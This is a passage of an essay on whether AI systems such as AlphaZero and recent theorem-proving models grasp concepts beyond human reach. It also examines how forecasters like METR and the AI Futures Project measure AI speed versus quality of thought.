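4. They checked that a weaker player could learn it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. It trained on some puzzles and then tried others it hadn't seen.
5. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

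After 50 rounds of training on a small set of puzzles, the student networks chose AlphaZero's moves as often as versions that had 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the same kind of course. Each tried puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

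| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

This is encouraging, but each round had only about four puzzles per concept, so one lucky guess can change a result. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests.

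The grandmasters also had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, so we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely with players of this standard, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

One example from chess shows what people could learn from AlphaZero. A grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to a different square, which provokes Black to advance a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. A few moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points for 6 by the usual count. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, and without that advance White would be losing.

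A strong player can follow this concept after seeing it, since provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ideas in ways that go against human principles. They suspect that people miss these combinations because they have been trained to associate certain ideas with certain positions. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. He or she seems to have learned to choose better among known concepts, which is a real gain in understanding but not obviously a new level of abstraction.

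The study also includes a rough measure of how far AlphaZero's chess extends beyond ours. In one of the network's later layers, positions from its own games varied in 8,269 independent ways, about 5% more than the 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. This figure measures the variety of the patterns, so we can't use it to determine how many levels of concepts build on one another.

### What the filter removed

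The researchers showed grandmasters only ideas that the student network could learn from a small set of puzzles. The method would therefore miss anything AlphaZero knew that nobody could learn this way. This filter made sense for researchers who wanted useful lessons, but anyone looking for ideas beyond human reach would need to study the discarded ones.

We don't know how many of those there were. The rule for choosing a student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, but that rule was about how little the student knew beforehand, so the figure doesn't mean that 97.6% were too hard to learn. The novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. Some ideas may never have become candidates, because the method could only find patterns that are weighted sums of the network's internal numbers.

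The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve may be more informative than the eight on which they did. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a case where learning failed and notes that the players had limited time. A few months of study, with a chance to check variations with AlphaZero, would show whether such concepts are hard or only unfamiliar.

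### Go after AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in March 2016. Its move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo estimated that a person would play it about one time in 10,000. Within two years, professionals could run similar programs at home.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the alternatives. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better decisions.

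People had studied Go for well over a thousand years, yet a few years with machines improved the best players, so people could learn at least some of what made the programs strong. It's harder to say whether the players understood what they learned. Someone who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program rates the moves, and a new move may have come from the player or from a program. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professional players improved most early in the game, where memorising helps most.

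A program can also be much stronger than people without understanding everything they understand. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the best Go programs. Its attacks showed that KataGo often failed to detect when a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. An experienced human player would have seen the danger, but KataGo earned its high rating by playing better than people in almost all other situations.

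### Theorems from machines

Mathematics gives machines more room for new ideas than a board game does, but most tests of mathematical skill don't measure them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026, up from a best score of about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score couldn't show that a model had ideas beyond human reach.

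Epoch AI tested AI models on 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The models solved two on a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts, at a computing cost of more than $220,000.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, one mathematician praised the model's "ingenious ideas", and Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, was impressed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the result has already inspired further work. If that is right, people have understood the idea well enough to use it in other work, which is a harder test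 than the grandmasters faced.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel exactly. Most people can picture the vortex, though very few could follow the proof that the terms cancel.

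About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that they wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 700 years to read them. Most of this text was presumably search that led nowhere, and mathematicians need to understand only the resulting proof.

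In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success on roughly 9%. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The paper puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

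OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts.

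Two larger results followed in the autumn. One of OpenAI's models proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another of the million-dollar problems. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

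### What a formally checked proof establishes

People accept several of these results because Lean, the proof checker used for the Mathlib library, has verified them. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules. A small core program checks the steps, so mathematicians need to trust that program but not the AI system that wrote the proof. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error like the one in the withdrawn papers.

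Somebody has to compare the formal statement proved in Lean with the original question, because Lean can't check that they match. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is greater than 2. If someone entered the theorem into Lean and forgot the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would count as a fully checked disproof. The Yang–Mills committee did make this comparison. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs, but when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet made the comparison for those results.

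The formal proof can also differ from the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper may therefore be studying an argument that nobody has formally checked.

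A checked proof establishes that a statement is true without explaining why. Lean checks a routine rearrangement and the central idea of a proof in the same way. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in English. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers within a day, and that mathematicians will now look for insights in it. At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take more than 23 working years.

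In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and having a computer check them. Mathematicians understand the strategy, which people devised, but half a century later nobody has a short explanation of why all the cases work out. There may be none, in which case people fail to grasp the proof only because it is long, and a mind with more abstract concepts would have nothing more to understand.

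### Whether the arguments can be followed

So far, many mathematicians find the AI-written papers very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up a solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Yang–Mills committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof it had accepted.

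By the teachability test, people's ability to verify a result without understanding it is evidence for a gap in understanding between them and the AI. But people have only just begun to apply that test here. The committee announced its verdict 15 days after OpenAI announced the result, and reading the proof in that time would have meant reading 76 pages a day. Experts took about three years to confirm that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was complete, and he was available to answer questions for some of that time.

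Bad writing would also explain much of the trouble people have following these papers. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own released models, about one of the high-profile results, it called the result a serious hallucination. If another AI system also can't follow a paper, the paper may be wrong or badly explained, and neither would show that its ideas are too hard for people in particular.

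Human authors can be just as hard to follow. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki published about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous claim about addition and prime factors. Very few mathematicians could understand them, but few people concluded that Mochizuki had a kind of mind that others lack. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that a crucial step in the proof had a gap.

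When experts can't follow a system's proof, having the system rewrite it would help show whether the problem is the writing or the ideas. If the system can rewrite its argument in 30 pages, answer questions and give examples, and experts then follow it, the first version was badly written. If they still can't follow it after years of good teaching, it becomes more likely that the ideas themselves are the problem.

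### New ideas and new combinations

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects people to learn a great deal from the October papers. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood their "clever new ideas" could do all sorts of new things with them. One of the results is a faster Fourier transform, a procedure that breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes time proportional to n log n, and many people suspected that no method could be faster. The new method replaces log n with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999. On a million data points this would save less than a trillionth of the work, so its value must come from the idea behind it.

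The kind of result also hints at whether a system did more than search quickly. A machine can sometimes disprove a conjecture by searching for one counterexample, which may take more speed than insight. Leech and colleagues count only 21% of the October results as counterexamples. The rest are mostly general proofs, which usually need a reason that holds in every case. However, OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can rarely see where an idea came from.

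Other results build on work by people. The Yang–Mills proof uses techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, OpenAI's model did what people could have done with more skilled mathematicians, which is close to the view that AI systems only think faster.

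In another example, OpenAI claims that its results of 26 October settle the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how strongly waves can stay focused. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) notes that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. Extending a proof from two dimensions to all of them can require a new idea, but mathematicians already knew which problem to attack and had methods to start from.

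Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations, alleged that OpenAI had obtained their data and used their ideas in the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denies this. On 20 November the two men announced a stronger solution of their own.

The Riemann hypothesis is the most promising place to look for something new. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's 17 million lines could contain either. But Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which he had shared months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If it is correct, at least one person proved the theorem without AI, whatever ideas the machine used.

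A proof that recombines known ideas can still contain a higher concept. Boolos's set N combines familiar ideas about sets, yet it shortens an impossibly long derivation to a page. To check whether a machine has introduced such a concept, researchers could search its Lean proof for new definitions that many later steps use, then measure how much longer the proof becomes without them. If 17 million lines depend on a few new definitions, people will have something specific to learn. If the lines are mostly separate calculations, the machine's advantage was probably that it could keep calculating for longer than people can.

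### Machine concepts without names

An idea may also be hard to teach because nobody has a word for it. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a machine's concept in ordinary language will sound like concepts people already have. They avoided this problem by showing grandmasters examples. They also graphed how the new concepts related to named ones, such as control of space, but they warn that their descriptions may miss much of what a concept involves.

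John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines develop new words for each other's concepts. To add a word to a language model, researchers create a new token and train only the numbers that represent it. The paper demonstrates this with one word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes them more varied.

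Hewitt and colleagues later asked models to explain such words. Some of the explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, which are words that models connect but people don't. For example, a model linked a new word for very short answers with the ordinary word "lack". Asking for a "lack" answer did produce a short one, though no person would have expected it to.

This shows that machines and people organise some concepts differently, but people already understand what a short answer is. A new word also lets people use a machine's concept without understanding it. To show that they understand it, they would need to predict what the word does in new cases and explain why.

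With enough work, people can discover that a machine's unnamed concept is one they already know. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. Its internal results looked meaningless at first, but the researchers eventually worked out that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the rotations using school trigonometry and read off the answer. Few people would choose this method, but anyone who knows trigonometry can learn it. Much larger models may contain methods that would take far longer to work out.

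### What an idea beyond people would look like

In chess and Go, people have learned at least some of what they tried to learn from stronger machines. In mathematics, one machine result seems to have led to further human work, and most of the others are too recent to judge. Nobody has identified a machine idea that experts still can't grasp after years of study with good explanations.

People's success in learning from these systems is weaker evidence against a gap in understanding than it seems, because researchers choose ideas that they think they can teach, as Schut and colleagues did, and people publish the lessons they managed to learn. An idea that nobody could learn would probably look like noise in a network's internal results, or like an unreadable passage in a long proof. Today's systems may also have few such ideas. Language models learned most of their mathematics from human writing,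 and AlphaZero learned only by playing games that people invented.

An unreadable proof would be evidence that a machine understands something people can't only if the machine could use the proof's idea in ways that people who had the text couldn't. The proof might be unreadable because it is long without containing any deep idea, like the proof of the four-colour theorem, or because it contains a simple idea that nobody has explained properly yet. Stronger evidence would be a machine using one concept from its proof of the Riemann hypothesis to settle a dozen similar problems in a few pages each, while mathematicians who had studied the concept for years could neither predict which problems it would solve nor solve one themselves. If a graduate student could do the same after a semester's course, the concept would be within human reach.

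## How AI forecasts put numbers on speed and on quality of thought

AI forecasters need to score a system's thinking now, on a scale that goes beyond the best human, and can't wait years to see whether graduate students can learn its concepts. Most of them convert quality into time or labour, so they count a mind as better if it can finish longer tasks or do the work of more people. This makes AI systems easy to compare, but it doesn't measure whether a system has higher-level concepts.

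### Measuring tasks in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known of these measures, the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

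METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, usually in software, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

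Suppose a system completes 80% of the tasks that take people one hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take sixteen. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, even if it finishes every task in ten minutes. METR says AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, for example by often writing a program in one go.

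How long a task takes people also depends on which concepts they know. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, at five seconds each, takes 58 days without sleep, but someone who knows the pairing trick needs about a minute. The time horizon therefore measures difficulty relative to what people already know. A system that completes a task with a new concept gets the same score as one that uses a familiar method.

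METR measures a task's length by how long it took people who finished it, so a task that nobody could finish has no length and can't go on the scale. Where METR lacks reliable times, it sometimes uses experts' estimates, but these also describe how long a person would take. A longer time horizon therefore can't show that a system understands something humans can't.

Performance on very long tasks is also hard to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). If a system completes most of those 31, few harder tasks remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%. Errors in the human completion times also matter more near the top of the range. METR (2026) estimates that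 correcting for them could shorten the longest 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

A system's horizon also varies widely across kinds of tasks. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, partly because models see poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

### Separating coding from judgement

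The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to keep speed and judgement apart. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats AI research as two skills. Coding turns an idea into a working experiment. Research taste is the judgement needed to set a direction, choose experiments and learn from the results. The group uses these milestones:

| Milestone | What the system can do |
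|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman coder | Match a coding staff in which everyone is as good as the best coder, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all the company's researchers, with taste equal to the best one's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher |
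| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The superhuman coder is defined mostly by speed and numbers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* says that the coder has to finish tasks in a thirtieth of the time, though it needn't think or write 30 times as fast, and that its job doesn't include choosing which experiments to run. Even the superhuman researcher only has to match the research taste of the best person at the company. Only the definitions of the last two milestones include ideas beyond any human's.

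The group originally used time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding. It reasoned that if AI systems eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite, so at some point it has to grow faster than exponentially. Nobody knows how much faster, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this one assumption can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

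In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

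The starting value for uplift is very uncertain. In an Anthropic survey in April, staff reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. The METR figure is probably an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Uplift is easier to interpret than a horizon of a month or a century, but it is more clearly a measure of speed.

### Judgement beyond the best researcher

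The group scores taste beyond the human range by imagining an endless supply of researchers from parallel Earths and asking how rare one as good as the AI would be. It converts this rarity into standard deviations, which measure distance from the average on a bell curve. If the best researcher at a company is 3 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent researcher is 9 above it. About one person in nine billion billion would be that good, so almost certainly no such person has ever lived.

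The model then converts standard deviations into the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The August update gives these values:

| Forecaster | Value per experiment, best researcher compared with the median | Rate at which AI taste improves |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 4 times (previously 3.7) | 2.3 (previously 2.1) |
| Brendan Halstead | 4.35 times | 2.69 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | about 4 times | 3 |

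A higher rate means that taste improves more for the same growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms.

If 3 standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 4, then 9 standard deviations multiply it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. A superintelligent researcher would get 64 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and 16 times as much as the best one. The model caps taste, which could reduce these figures. The group checked the exponential pattern against a survey of 12 people. The survey covered only differences between human researchers, so the factor of 16 is an extrapolation.

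It also assumes that superhuman judgement is more of the same judgement that good researchers already have. If a machine's advantage came from a new concept, as it does for someone who has thought of Boolos's set N, the figure of 16 might be far too low for some problems and far too high for others.

Measurements of AI taste give conflicting results even within the human range. Early results from P-Zero Research, cited by Halstead, put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on tasks with verifiable answers. Anthropic had models score research proposals and checked whether the scores matched recorded preferences between pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that its human researchers would match them 77% of the time. Unless the recorded preferences reflect how the experiments turned out, a model with better judgement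 than people would lose points for rightly disagreeing with them.

### When experiments set the pace

Suppose a project needs 12 experiments, one after another. Each takes two weeks to plan and analyse and two weeks to run, so the team spends half its time waiting. A team with better judgement might reach the same result with four experiments:

| Team | Weeks thinking | Weeks waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
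| Human researchers | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Ten times as fast | 2.4 | 24 | 26.4 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Better choices at human speed | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Better choices, infinitely fast | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Infinitely fast thought only halves the time the project takes, while better choices cut it to a third even at human thinking speed. The first limit is an example of Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If a fraction *w* of the work can't go any faster, speeding up the rest can shorten the whole by at most a factor of 1/*w*.

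A fast thinker can use its speed to choose better. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person could put the equivalent of centuries of human thought into each choice in a few hours. The same computing power might then produce both faster thinking and better choices. But a forecaster still has to estimate the two gains separately, because extra thinking shortens the wait for results only if it improves the choice. More thought can't replace running an experiment if nobody could predict its result from what is already known.

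Running experiments at the same time also reduces waiting if none depends on the results of another and the company has enough hardware. Because AI companies have limited computing power for experiments, the AI Futures Project expects further gains in coding to matter less and less, but expects better research taste to keep increasing what a company learns from each experiment.

The group also asks whether improvements in taste alone could make AI research accelerate. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and an endless series would fit into 40 months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, the doublings continue but come less and less often. In the group's December 2025 model, the second pattern was the median case when only taste improved, though successive doublings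 got faster in 38% of the simulations. Lifland has since raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves, which makes acceleration more likely.

### Whether thinking is enough

On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He says no intelligence could figure out how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, or produce a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about every past fusion experiment. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, but he thinks a problem such as human immortality would still need experiments on many generations of living organisms.

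People sometimes miss answers that are in the existing data, though he is right that some answers aren't there. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. A better mind might have done so decades earlier from the same observations.

Even when new data are necessary, better judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed to get them. If researchers would otherwise run five ten-year trials in a row and find a treatment that works only in the fifth, testing that treatment first saves 40 years. The remaining trial still takes ten years unless someone also finds an earlier sign that the treatment works.

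In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between Kelly's and the belief in instant results. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a little extra intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. He listed limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments, missing data, chaotic systems and human laws. He still thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, partly because clever systems would find ways around some of these limits. This tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than about a tenth of the original time.

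In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. He thought systems that could build their successors on their own might be only one or two years away. This forecast is compatible with the earlier essay, though it sounds bolder, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers and don't have to wait for cells to age. His company benefits when people believe such forecasts, so independent estimates deserve more weight.

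### Feedback in AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made such an estimate. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. The economists asked when this loop would make progress keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. In their model it does if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

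- **The return to research.** The economists estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling each year, so they set this number at 1.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models across many benchmarks. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in their units.
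- **The gain in research effort from each extra point.** Nobody has measured this well. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has risen by about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold rise in productivity over those 16 points.

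Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which supports their conclusion. But other inputs could weaken the conclusion. One estimate they cite puts progress in algorithms at a factor of 10 a year instead of 3. If only that input changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

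The economists also treat better thinking as equivalent to more copies. They count AI researchers by multiplying the number of copies by a factor for capability. Older data suggest that one extra point on the index is worth about 16 to 35% more copies, so a system 10 points better would be worth between 4.5 and 20 copies of the weaker one. This may be reasonable on average, but in Boolos's problem no number of copies could finish the proof without the right concept. The economists say the returns to intelligence are poorly understood.

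AI systems might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the results, but much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. Even within AI research, progress can speed up briefly and then stall. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think agents find only the easy improvements. In this comparison, a faster robot picks the low apples sooner, but it has to be taller to reach the higher ones.

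Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any one of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys of experts have the same difficulty putting numbers on quality of thought as the forecasting models do. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

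None of these questions distinguishes thinking better from thinking faster. A survey could do so by asking whether an AI system will, by a given year, solve a problem using an idea that the best human researchers couldn't learn to use after ten years of good teaching.
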